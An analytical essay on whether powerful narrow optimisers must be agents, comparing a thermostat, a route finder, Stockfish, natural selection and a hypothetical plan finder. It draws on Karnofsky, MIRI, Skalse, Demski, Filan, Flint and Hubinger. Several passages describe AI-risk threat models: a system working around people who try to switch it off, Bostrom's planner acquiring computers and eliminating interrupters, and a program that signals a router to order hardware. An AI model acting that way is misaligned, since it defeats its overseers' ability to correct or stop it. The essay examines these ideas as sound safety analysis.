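# Must a Narrow System Capable of Global Optimisation Be an Agent?

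## The question, and five systems to test it on

Optimisation is the selection of the best option from a set, by some rule that ranks the options. Computers do a lot of it, for example when they route delivery vans, price airline seats and pick chess moves. An agent, roughly speaking, has a goal and chooses its actions for their effects on its surroundings, as people and animals do. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a very powerful optimiser must be an agent, and in particular whether a narrow one must be. A narrow system deals with few subjects or has few ways to affect anything. If such a system can optimise powerfully without having goals, people might get much of the benefit of advanced AI from programs that have no reason to resist correction or gather resources.

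Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that a system can be a powerful optimiser without being an agent. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The relevant passage, which circulates as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anybody into driving it. Karnofsky put the chess engine Rybka in the same class, and expected that far more general AI could also work as a tool, which computes and displays an answer and leaves people to act on it.

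MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from much the same software. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2025) argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". The example is again a chess engine, Stockfish, which finds new plans that lead towards checkmate whatever the opponent does. MIRI adds that this requires no human-like desires or emotions, but that a system able to complete large projects in the real world would work around obstacles, including people trying to switch it off, just as persistently.

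So chess engines serve as evidence for both sides, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about words.

### The basic terms

An optimisation problem has a search space *X*, which is the set of candidates, and an objective *f*, which gives each candidate *x* a score *f*(*x*). If lower scores are better, a global optimum is a candidate *x*\* for which *f*(*x*\*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. A local optimum only has to score at least as well as its neighbours, the candidates that differ from it by some small change.

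Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives the small example of a program that finds the square root of two. Let *X* be the real numbers and let *f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)². The program starts from a guess of 1, where the score is 1, computes the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. At 1.4 the score has fallen to 0.0016, and at the square root of two it is zero. Since a square is never negative, this is a global optimum, tied with the negative root.

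Usually no such floor is available. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a search over round trips, and the number of possible trips is more than 367,000 digits long. A tour is a local optimum if swapping any two stops would not shorten it, but a quite different tour may still be shorter. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* recounts that by mid-December 2024 a fast approximate method had produced tours of the same length in three independent runs. The team was confident that this length was very close to the best possible. Proving that it was the best took another two months, during which the team had a global optimum without knowing it.

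The evaluator is whatever computes a candidate's score. For a walking tour, it adds up travel times, and the sum is exact. In chess, it usually has to estimate, because the result of the game lies many moves ahead, and the candidate with the best estimate may not be the best move. An evaluator can also be outside the program. An engineer who tries out settings on a working nail factory and counts the nails is using the factory as the evaluator.

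A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. A world model is information inside a system that could be used to predict the results of its actions. For example, a driver who turns left at every blue sign has a policy, but may lack a world model, such as a map, that shows where each turn leads.

### Two meanings of "global optimisation"

In mathematics, the "global" in "global optimisation" refers to the search space. A program that picks the best of nine opening squares at noughts and crosses has performed global optimisation, even though its choice has no important consequences. In discussions of AI risk, the phrase can suggest pushing the state of the world towards a target despite obstacles. A clearer name for that is world-steering.

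Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) draws nearly the same distinction, except that the environment a system steers may be small or simulated. A linear-program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities under constraints such as a budget, optimises in the mathematical sense. But if its output were connected to some environment, there would be no reason to expect the environment to move in any particular direction. The reverse case is a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It learns to push its environment systematically towards reward, but it runs no optimisation algorithm internally.

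Skalse's example of an argument that slides from one meaning to the other comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines software with sophisticated methods for finding the answer to a user's question. The software might plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. One of the plans it finds might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The argument starts with a powerful search through candidate answers and ends with world-steering, and Skalse finds no explanation of how the one becomes the other.

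For the argument to work at that point, buying computers would have to be among the candidates that the software compares, and the evaluation would have to reflect what buying them achieves. A linear-program solver meets neither condition, and running it faster adds nothing to its search space. Some designs might meet both. A commenter on Skalse's post described a program that chooses which subprogram to run next by predicting which will deliver the answer soonest. It might choose one that makes the circuits emit radio signals, reaches a nearby router and orders more hardware. A remedy proposed in the same exchange is to score subprograms by a fixed formula for their speed, so that outside help doesn't improve their scores. Bostrom's passage therefore has a gap at this step, and whether it can be filled depends on the system's design as well as its strength.

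Another commenter denied that there were two meanings, since every computation is a physical process and changes the world by running. Running a computation does change the world, but Skalse's second sense requires that a system systematically bring about some state of its environment. A computer warms its room without holding the room at any particular temperature.

The case is harder when the candidates are themselves plans for acting in the world. Suppose someone encoded the workings of the world as a huge logical formula and had a solver find the actions that would achieve a given result. One participant in the discussion first classed this with the systems that steer. When asked about a solver that finds the plan but never carries it out, the same participant tentatively moved it back to the other class.

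### Three readings of "must"

The claim that a powerful optimiser must be an agent can be definitional, structural or practical, and different evidence would settle each version.

On the definitional reading, optimisers are agents because of what the words mean. Nate Soares of MIRI comes close to this view in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. It is then almost a tautology that a system that succeeds at long and difficult tasks has wants. Experiments can't test a claim like this. We can only fix the definition, apply it to undisputed cases, and check whether it still supports the conclusions people draw from it. The glossary entry *Optimizer*, for instance, treats agents as only one type of optimiser, and notes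 that on most definitions a system can undergo optimisation without containing a separate thing that does the optimising.

The dispute over chess engines is largely of this sort. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a reply to MIRI, points out that such a program does not bait weaker opponents, protest at illegal moves or seek out more games to win. If we describe it as "trying to win", we can predict its choices among legal moves very well, but nothing else about it. A member of MIRI's staff answered that chess systems do pursue a goal, and that they are safe because they have so few possible actions. Neither side expects a chess engine to do anything away from the board. They disagree about whether persistence within the game is enough to justify the word "goal".

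On the structural reading, anything that optimises well enough must contain the internal parts of an agent, such as a world model, a stored goal and some means of planning. A theorem deriving those parts from good performance would support this claim, as would finding them in every strong system whose internals researchers examine. One strong system without them would refute the claim in its universal form. Behaviour alone cannot settle the question, because a system can steer without any inner search, as Skalse's table-based learner does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) separates behavioural research, which attributes goals wherever doing so helps to predict what a system does, from mechanistic research, which looks for distinct internal states that correspond to those goals. Knowing what a system is for does not settle the question either. In *Risks from Learned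 Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its developers optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

On the practical reading, optimisers without goals are possible, but people will build or train agents anyway. They may do so deliberately because, as Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, systems confined to computing and advising will lose out to more capable ones that act. They may also do so unintentionally, if training turns a system that only searches into one that steers. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that a program could become far better than any human at proving theorems while having no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this might well be feasible, but said that much of the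 worry was about "what happens first", given methods like today's. A goalless theorem prover would therefore not count against the practical claim. The evidence for or against it lies in what developers build, how well tools perform compared with agents on the same work, and what training produces when nobody asked for an agent. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would by default be a tool as a forecast that can be checked.

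### The five systems

The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists about twenty cases for testing definitions, including a thermostat, a chess program and natural selection. Those three appear below, along with a route finder and an imaginary planner, which both follow Karnofsky's model of a tool.

**A thermostat** takes in the temperature of a room and a setting that somebody has chosen, say 20 degrees. It compares the two numbers and does no search. It outputs a signal that turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

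**A route finder** takes a list of stops, such as bars or delivery addresses, and a table of travel times between them. For the Korean bars, the table held 3,361,795,003 entries, one for each pair, taken from mapping software. The program searches the possible orders of the stops by branch and bound. It divides the tours into groups, calculates a lower bound on the travel time of the tours in each group, and discards the group if that bound is no better than the best tour found so far. For the Korean bars, it produced a walk of 178 days and a proof that no walk is shorter, given the times in the table.

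**A chess engine.** Stockfish takes in a position and commands as text. Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, prints an error and shuts down if either is invalid. The engine searches sequences of legal moves and drops a line once it finds a reply that makes the line worse for one player than an alternative already available. A neural network evaluates positions. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page, it works from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces. The previous version, Stockfish 18, could search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. For endings with up to seven pieces, the engine can also consult stored tables that show exactly which moves preserve a win or a draw. It outputs a move and a score.

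**Natural selection.** The input is a population with heritable differences, together with its environment. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce new candidates, each of which must exist as an organism before it can be scored. MIRI describes the target as inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. No component computes this number. Organisms leave descendants or fail to, and the output is a later population with a different mix of genes.

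**A plan finder.** Nobody has built this system in the form described here. It takes in a fixed body of data about a company, its markets and the people it deals with. It searches possible sequences of purchases and messages, predicts the profit from each, and prints the sequence with the highest predicted profit. Karnofsky describes a tool as a program with two instructions: calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data, and then summarise the calculation for the user. An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to execute the action. The plan finder has only the tool's two instructions. If more data would improve the plan, it can print a suggestion that someone collect the data. It makes no purchases and sends no messages, and its readers decide whether to follow the plan.

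## Optimisation: search, control and self-correcting systems

A route finder and a thermostat both reliably reach a particular kind of result. The route finder compares candidate routes and outputs one, while the thermostat keeps correcting the temperature of a room without comparing candidates. Researchers have proposed definitions of optimisation that cover the route finder, the thermostat or both, and whether an optimiser must by definition be an agent depends on which one we adopt.

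### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that does not depend on how a system works. We rank all the possible outcomes, find the share that are at least as good as the one reached, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimisation power = −log₂ (possibilities at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possibilities)

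Each extra bit means that the system has hit a target half as large.

Suppose a delivery van leaves a depot, makes ten stops and returns. There are 10! orders for the stops, but if travel times are the same in both directions, this counts each route twice, so there are 10!/2 = 1,814,400 routes. If one is shorter than all the others, finding it counts as log₂ 1,814,400, or about 20.8, bits of optimisation. Finding any of the best thousand counts as at least 10.8 bits. A route picked at random has an even chance of scoring one bit or more.

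The number of bits grows quickly with the size of the problem. The mathematician William Cook mentions in *The Traveling Salesman Problem* that Amazon's drivers each make 150 or more stops. The best tour of 150 stops is worth about 872 bits. The shortest tour of the Korean bars is worth about 1.22 million bits, based on the University of Waterloo's count of the possible tours. An observer can calculate these figures from a ranking of the tours, without attributing any preference to the program.

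Counting possibilities only works if they are equally likely to begin with. In general, the measure needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution, for example over what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose an unheated room would be within a degree of 20°C for one hour in eight. A thermostat that keeps it there scores 3 bits at any given hour. In a milder climate, where the room would be in that range half the time anyway, the same thermostat scores 1 bit.

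Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula contains no term for effort, such as the number of candidates tried, and mostly reflects the size of the problem. This is clearly true for routes. The best tour of 22 cities scores about 64 bits, and Cook quotes a newspaper's claim that computing it would take 1,000 years. A phone using modern methods can find it almost instantly. A program that looked up the answer in a file would also score 64 bits. The measure describes a result, and we can't tell from the result alone whether a search, a lookup or an agent produced it.

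Yudkowsky adds two conditions for describing something as an optimiser. The description must improve our predictions, and there must be no better description that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. The description is useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take. Yudkowsky points out that this depends on what the observer knows. A mind that could follow every step in a human brain might have no use for the idea that humans have goals.

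### How a search proves that its answer is the best

*Branch and Bound Algorithms* (Clausen, 1999) gives the example of a cyclist who wants to visit eight places on the Danish island of Bornholm and return to the start. There are 7!/2 = 2,520 round trips. Clausen labels the places A to H, and the trip in alphabetical order has length 100. The following steps prove that no trip is shorter.

We first need a lower bound, a length that no round trip can beat. Every round trip uses two links at each of the eight places, and the two shortest links at each place add up to 193 in total. Adding up a trip's links place by place counts each link twice, so no trip can be shorter than half of 193, which is 96.5. The distances are whole numbers, so the bound is 97. There may be no trip of that length, since the shortest links need not form a single loop.

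Next we split the trips into those that use the link A–B and those that do not. Without A–B, the two shortest links at A add up to 30 instead of 26, and those at B to 30 instead of 24. The total rises from 193 to 203, so every trip in this group has a length of at least 102. We already have a trip of length 100, so we can discard the whole group without looking at any trip in it. We then split the remaining trips by another link, and so on:

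| Trips in the group | No trip is shorter than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without A–B | 102 | Discard |
| With A–B, without B–C | 103 | Discard |
| With the links above, without C–D | 100 | Discard |
| With the links above, without E–F | 106 | Discard |
| With the links above, without F–G | 101 | Discard |

Only trips that use all five links remain. They contain the chains A–B–C–D and E–F–G, with H on its own, and these can be joined into a loop in four ways. The four trips have lengths 100, 105, 111 and 112. The alphabetical trip is therefore a global optimum, and we had to measure only four of the 2,520 trips.

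A computer does the same, keeping a list of the groups it has not yet dealt with. When the list is empty, the best tour found so far is the answer. For the Korean bars, the team started from the same rule about two links at each stop, but let links take fractional values and then added many more rules that every real tour obeys, each of which can raise the lower bound. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that the search then needed only 2,121 subproblems, though the whole computation took the equivalent of about 44 years on a single processor core.

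This procedure does not sense or act on the outside world. The distance table is fixed before the search starts, and the only output is a tour with a proof. The lower bound does not depend on how anyone will use the tour, and the program needs no model of itself or of the computer it runs on. The steps can be done by hand. Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, recounts that Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne set out the main ideas in 1957 as a way of writing proofs. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig, who had no computer and worked on desk calculators, published an automatic version in 1960.

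The researchers, who are agents, helped somewhat with the Korean record. They can press start and wait when a problem has about two thousand stops, but for the largest problems they switch between methods and test ways of splitting the tours while the computation runs.

Simulated annealing is a search method without such a proof. It starts from any tour and repeatedly proposes a small change. The program accepts any change that shortens the tour. It accepts a change that lengthens the tour by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, called the temperature, falls during the run. A change that adds 5 to the length has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and 0.7% when T is 1. Accepting longer tours early in the run lets the program escape local optima.

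If the temperature falls slowly enough, annealing is certain to approach the global optimum in the long run. However, *Towards a Lower Bound for the Average Case Runtime of Simulated Annealing* (Manthey and van Rhijn, 2022) points out that for tours of *n* places the guarantee requires on the order of *n*ⁿ steps, more than it would take to check every tour. For the van's depot and ten stops, *n*ⁿ is about 285 billion, while there are about 1.8 million possible tours. In practice, people stop the program long before the guarantee applies. The paper also studies random problems in which every link has a length between 0 and 1. If the temperature stays fixed and the process settles down, the expected tour length grows at least in proportion to the number of places, while the shortest tour stays about the same length.

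Annealing may still happen to stop at the best tour, in which case it scores as many bits as branch-and-bound. Branch-and-bound's advantage is that its lower bounds guarantee the tour is the best. Adding sensors or a stored desire for short tours would not improve that guarantee.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) classifies methods like these as selection. A selection process can try any candidate in the search space and get a score for each one, and only its final output matters. Trying a bad tour only wastes a little computing time. A control process gets only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly every possible course and keep the best. Each turn affects where it can still go, and by the time the full result is known, it is too late to choose a different course.

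The measure in bits is much easier to apply to selection than to control. We can count the tours that a route finder might have printed. A missile's alternative flights never took place, so we have to decide which were possible and how likely each was. The missile's objective may also not be written down anywhere in it, in which case we have to infer it.

Demski asks when a powerful controller becomes an agent, and considers several examples. A bottle cap has no real sensors or moving parts. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting the temperature. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, but its target isn't represented in any single place. A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target, but it probably steers by formula (Demski is not sure about real missiles). A chess program is a controller within the game, because it cannot take a move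 back, but it chooses each move by searching through a great many possible moves.

The chess program illustrates a common pattern. According to Demski, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. This observation about engineering doesn't settle whether training produces such a search when nobody designs one. If strong controllers usually contain a search, we might expect to find one inside a strong agent. But that doesn't mean a strong search must be inside a controller. The route finder, for example, is a strong search that isn't.

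However, an efficient search involves some control of its own. The program has to choose which candidates to examine next, and it can't recover the time each examination takes. The researchers who adjusted the Korean computation as it ran were doing part of this job. But this is control over the course of a calculation, and a program can be very good at choosing which group of tours to split next without having any influence on traffic.

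When a controller contains a search, we can judge the search as selection, by whether it finds the best option according to its world model, or as control, by whether the real results are good. The plan finder could print the plan with the highest predicted profit, and so score the maximum number of bits over its search space, but its users could still lose money because the data were wrong.

Demski does not find a sharp line between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because a chess search relies on estimates and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Whether only the final result counts does not separate them either, because natural selection seems to be selection even though real organisms live and die at every stage. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and admits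 to being "still somewhat confused" about it.

### The bottle-cap objection

On a natural definition that covers both selection and control, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. Daniel Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that this definition is too broad. A bottle cap makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

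Filan concedes that the cap does not count as an optimiser for Yudkowsky, because we can describe it more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. But Filan is uncomfortable with this objection, since a program could still be an optimiser even if we had its full source code and could predict it step by step. The objection does not apply to the second counterexample, a liver, because a liver is hard to describe. Without a liver, its owner would earn no money, but it seems wrong to conclude that the liver is optimising a bank balance.

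The same definition also leaves out some real optimisers, as Filan argues in the later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A case of this kind would be a delivery firm that keeps a second route finder on standby to take over if the first fails. Removing the first would not make the van's route any longer, but while it is running, it is searching for the shortest route in the usual way.

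Filan wanted a better definition because a developer might train a neural network without realising that the network itself performs optimisation, and it would be safer to discover this from the network's workings than by running it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of nobody who had produced a definition of that kind.

### Looking for an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues follow Filan's advice to look inside the system. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective "that is explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, however it behaves. A bottle cap has been optimised, but it runs no such algorithm and so is not an optimiser. The same is true of most image-classifying networks. Planning programs are optimisers, and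 so are the learning algorithms that adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors.

This definition excludes the bottle cap and the liver, but it also excludes a thermostat, which represents its target explicitly but does not search. It excludes plants too, and Demski objects that plants can achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. If we are worried about systems that push the world towards particular states, a definition that excludes every controller without an internal search may leave out some that matter.

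Hubinger and colleagues chose the definition because they were ultimately concerned about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search would give a system coherent objectives, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. So even on their account, finding a search inside a program does not establish that it has a goal in the world.

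Their treatment of evolution is also hard to reconcile with the definition. They call evolution an optimiser that selects organisms for genetic fitness, but nothing in nature stores that objective or computes an organism's score. They do warn that the comparison is only an evocative analogy.

### Systems that recover from disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead looks at the behaviour of a whole system, including whatever is being optimised. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after a disturbance.

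If someone overwrites the square-root program's current estimate of 1.4 with 3, the program computes the slope at 3, moves to 2.916 and carries on down to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if we changed a central number while they were running. The square-root program's basin of attraction is limited, though Flint says it will recover from any number. With the step size in Flint's code, overwriting the estimate with −1 sends it to the negative root, and overwriting it with 100 sends it to about −3,899 and then further and further away.

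A tree is also an optimising system. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk, it can sprout again. Billiard balls in motion are not, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint compares optimising systems in three respects:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, the system can recover from. A ball rolling into a valley will be stopped by a wall. If a robot is there to lift it over, the ball still reaches the bottom.
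- Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are separate. No part of the tree optimises the rest.
- Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball uphill. To give a tree leaves of another shape, we would have to change the genes in all its cells.

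Flint suggests that retargetability may be related to what we mean by an agent. If so, a thermostat is closer to an agent than a tree is in this respect, because anyone can change its target by turning the dial. The tree, however, can survive far worse damage.

Flint uses the definition to answer Filan. A capped bottle is not an optimising system, because the target set (water inside) is no smaller than the set of starting points, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimiser, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimising system that needs a liver.

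The answer about the cap is convincing, and the one about the liver is reasonable. But Filan wanted to examine a part, such as a trained network, and tell whether it optimises. The answer about the liver doesn't let us do this, because to apply Flint's test we have to run the whole system and disturb it.

### What the definitions imply for the five systems

The measure in bits applies to all five systems once someone supplies a ranking and a baseline. The other definitions divide them up differently:

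| System | Selection or control | An optimising system in Flint's sense? | Searches internally for an explicit objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Control | Yes, together with the room | No |
| Route finder | Selection | Only weakly | Yes |
| Chess engine | Control over the game, selection within each move | Yes, together with the board and an opponent it can beat | Yes |
| Natural selection | Selection | Perhaps, if the environment stays the same | No explicit objective |
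| Plan finder | Selection | Only if people carry out its plans | Yes |

The route finder reaches the same answer from any valid starting tour, but it recovers badly if we interfere while it is running. If someone overwrites the stored tour with a worse one after the program has found the best tour and discarded every group that could contain another as good, it never goes back to those groups, and it prints a wrong answer. Simulated annealing would continue from the worse tour, and might well recover if the temperature were still high. So the route finder is less of an optimising system, in Flint's sense, than simulated annealing, even though only the route finder can prove that a tour is globally optimal. The ability to find the best candidate and the ability to recover from disturbance are different properties, and a system can have a great deal of either with little of the other.

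In the plan finder example, what counts as an optimising system depends on where we draw the boundary. The computer by itself arrives at a plan but does not change the company's bank balance. If employees carry out each plan and rerun the program whenever something goes wrong, the company as a whole may recover from setbacks and move towards high profits. It would then be an optimising system that contains agents, the employees.

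None of these definitions makes every optimiser an agent. The measure in bits doesn't require an agent, because an observer can supply the ranking. The route finder meets the internal-search definition, although it neither senses nor acts. Flint says that optimising systems are a larger class than goal-directed agents, and gives the tree as an example of an optimising system that isn't an agent. Control comes closest to agency because a controller acts on its surroundings, but controllers include devices as simple as thermostats.

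We can make the definitional claim true by stipulation if we reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that steer their surroundings past obstacles, and call any such system an agent. Soares's behaviourist sense of "wants" is much like this. But thermostats then become agents, so being an agent no longer suggests that a system will resist being switched off. The Korean route finder also stops being an optimiser, despite its 1.22 million bits, so the claim no longer applies to powerful search of the mathematical kind.

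A critical reviewer of Flint's post defines agency more narrowly, as "agency = optimization + learning", meaning that an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, and complains that Flint offers only trees. Flint's square-root program is a trivial example, and the route finder is a much stronger one. The reviewer's more serious point is that agency is hard to avoid in systems powerful enough to have a decisive effect on the world. That claim is about what such systems require or what their builders will end up with, and a definition of optimisation cannot settle it.

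## Narrowness: four ways a system can be limited

People call chess engines, route planners and programs that design proteins "narrow", but they may have different limits in mind. Four are worth separating:

- which objectives a system accepts;
- which subjects it models, meaning the parts of the world it holds usable information about;
- which outputs it can give;
- how far its effects reach, once people or machines act on those outputs.

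A system can have one of these limits without the others. A linear-program solver accepts objectives from any field, whether the quantities are tonnes of animal feed or hours of crew time, but it has no information about feed or crews beyond the numbers it is given. The plan finder accepts only one objective, profit, but has a broad model of a company and its surroundings.

| System | Objectives | Subjects | Outputs | Reach of effects |
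|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Any temperature on its dial | None, only a reading | On or off | One building |
| Route finder | A short tour of any list of stops | Travel times | An order of stops | One van, or a city's traffic |
| Chess engine | Winning at chess | Chess positions | A legal move and a score | One game |
| Natural selection | Reproductive success in the current environment | None | Any heritable change | All life on Earth |
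| Plan finder | Profit | A company, its markets and the people around it | A printed plan | Whatever its readers do with the plan |

Natural selection has the widest effects of the five and no model of anything.

How narrow an output is depends on what it can convey. A chess move is usually one choice among a few dozen, which amounts to five or six bits. A page of text can carry thousands of bits, enough to make arguments and threats. The plan finder can only print, but it can describe any order, and a persuasive plan may lead a reader to place that order.

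It is also hard to count a system's uses. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that if "social media" counts as a use, a language model looks very general, but an encryption algorithm looks even more general. Measured by revenue, BlackRock's trading system Aladdin is probably more general than any language model. The paper uses the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and acknowledges that this is not fully rigorous. This is a reasonable measure of the first limit, but it doesn't cover how far the system's effects reach.

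### A narrow model with wide effects

A route planner that millions of people use needs to model only roads and travel times, but it can affect a whole city. Suppose 1,000 drivers go from a suburb to the centre each morning by one of two routes, each with a bridge and a motorway. A bridge takes *n*/50 minutes when *n* drivers use it, and a motorway always takes 25 minutes. The northern route starts with its bridge, and the southern route ends with one. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 10 minutes and every trip takes 35.

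The city then opens a two-minute link between the halfway points, which lets drivers cross both bridges and skip both motorways. The first bridge and the link together take at most 22 minutes, while the southern motorway takes 25. The link and the second bridge are also always faster than the northern motorway. A planner that shows each driver the fastest route therefore sends all 1,000 over both bridges. Each bridge now takes 20 minutes, so the whole trip takes 42. Nobody can save time by switching, because either old route would take 45.

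This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Drivers who knew the roads well would end up in the same jam without software, but a popular planner can bring it about faster. Every answer is a global optimum for the driver who asked, given what the other drivers do. If the planner minimised the average travel time instead, it could bring trips back to 35 minutes by telling everyone to avoid the link. Each driver would then have a reason to ignore the advice, since a lone driver on the link would arrive in about 22 minutes.

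Wide effects do not imply world-steering. The planner makes the whole city late, but if the city closed the link, trips would return to 35 minutes and the planner would do nothing to prevent it.

### No search method is best at everything

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method beats its rivals on every problem, at least among methods that learn about an objective only by trying candidates. Any two of these methods perform equally well if we average their performance over all possible objectives on a finite search space and count only distinct candidates.

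An example with three boxes shows why. Boxes A, B and C may each hold a coin or be empty, and we may open two. The first method always opens A and then B. The second opens A, then the nearby box B if A held a coin, or C if A was empty. The second method looks cleverer because it responds to what it finds.

There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and each corresponds to a different objective. The methods get different results in only two of them. If the only coin is in B, the first method finds it and the second does not. If the only coin is in C, the reverse happens. Over all eight cases, each method finds eight coins. No cleverer rule would help, because whatever we have found so far, an unopened box holds a coin in exactly half of the remaining cases.

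Now suppose we learn that nobody puts a coin in B without putting one in A. Six cases remain, and the second method does better in one and equally well in the other five. It is now the better method because it happens to suit the way people fill the boxes.

Wolpert and Macready stress that someone has to know a problem's structure and choose a method that fits it, because the structure alone isn't enough. Researchers have spent years doing this for the shortest-tour problem. Wolpert and Macready's later *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* again stresses that beating random search takes knowledge of the particular problem.

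The theorem covers simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms, but not branch and bound, which scores partial solutions as well as complete ones. Finding the record walk around Korean bars relied on scoring partial tours, which is possible because the length of a tour is the sum of the lengths of its links.

General optimisers may still be possible. When the search space is large, nearly all possible objectives are patternless lists of scores that nobody will ever want to optimise. The problems people care about share regularities. For example, similar candidates often have similar scores. A method that exploits these regularities can do well on most practical problems, with its good results offset in the average by bad ones on objectives that never arise. A general system could also contain many specialised methods and pick one to suit the problem.

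The theorem implies that a strong search of this kind must fit its problem, and the knowledge needed for that fit can be confined to one subject. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build strong narrow systems, but it doesn't rule out strong broad ones. The theorem also doesn't address whether an optimiser needs goals of its own.

### Definitions that build in breadth

Some definitions of intelligence require breadth. The LessWrong Wiki gives Yudkowsky's definition as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means a result counts for less if it took more resources, and "cross-domain" means success in one field is not enough. The chess engine Stockfish is an extremely strong optimiser but has little intelligence by this definition.

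The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar definition, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version gives each policy π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight. This weighting avoids the no-free-lunch result, because environments with short programs have patterns that a policy can exploit. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no general procedure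 finds the shortest program.

A chess engine can earn a good reward only in environments that amount to chess, which make up a tiny part of the sum. Improving the engine would barely raise its score, even if it then beat every other engine.

Definitions like these make it trivially true that a highly intelligent system must be general, but they don't imply that a powerful optimiser must be general, because optimisation power in bits doesn't require breadth. Legg and Hutter's measure also can't establish that optimisers must be agents, because it assumes an agent interacting with an environment.

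### Whether AlphaZero could become a general agent

A system that starts out narrow might not stay narrow. Bostrom suggested that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from a powerful search. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg reject this in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020). Their example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. They count it as superintelligent at chess because they define intelligence relative to an agent's desires, however specialised.

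Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent needs beliefs, which represent the world, and desires, which dispose it to act. Better beliefs alone cannot give it anything to aim for.
2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are "productive", meaning that they can direct its behaviour in many different situations.
3. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but it can get new desires only from the desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer.
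4. Unproductive desires cannot produce more productive ones.

It follows that a specialised agent cannot turn itself into a general one, however much it improves its abilities.

For Jebari and Lundborg, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, and this need not involve any feeling. We may attribute desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They treat even a thermostat as an agent, though its only desire is to send a signal when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, not to keep the room comfortable.

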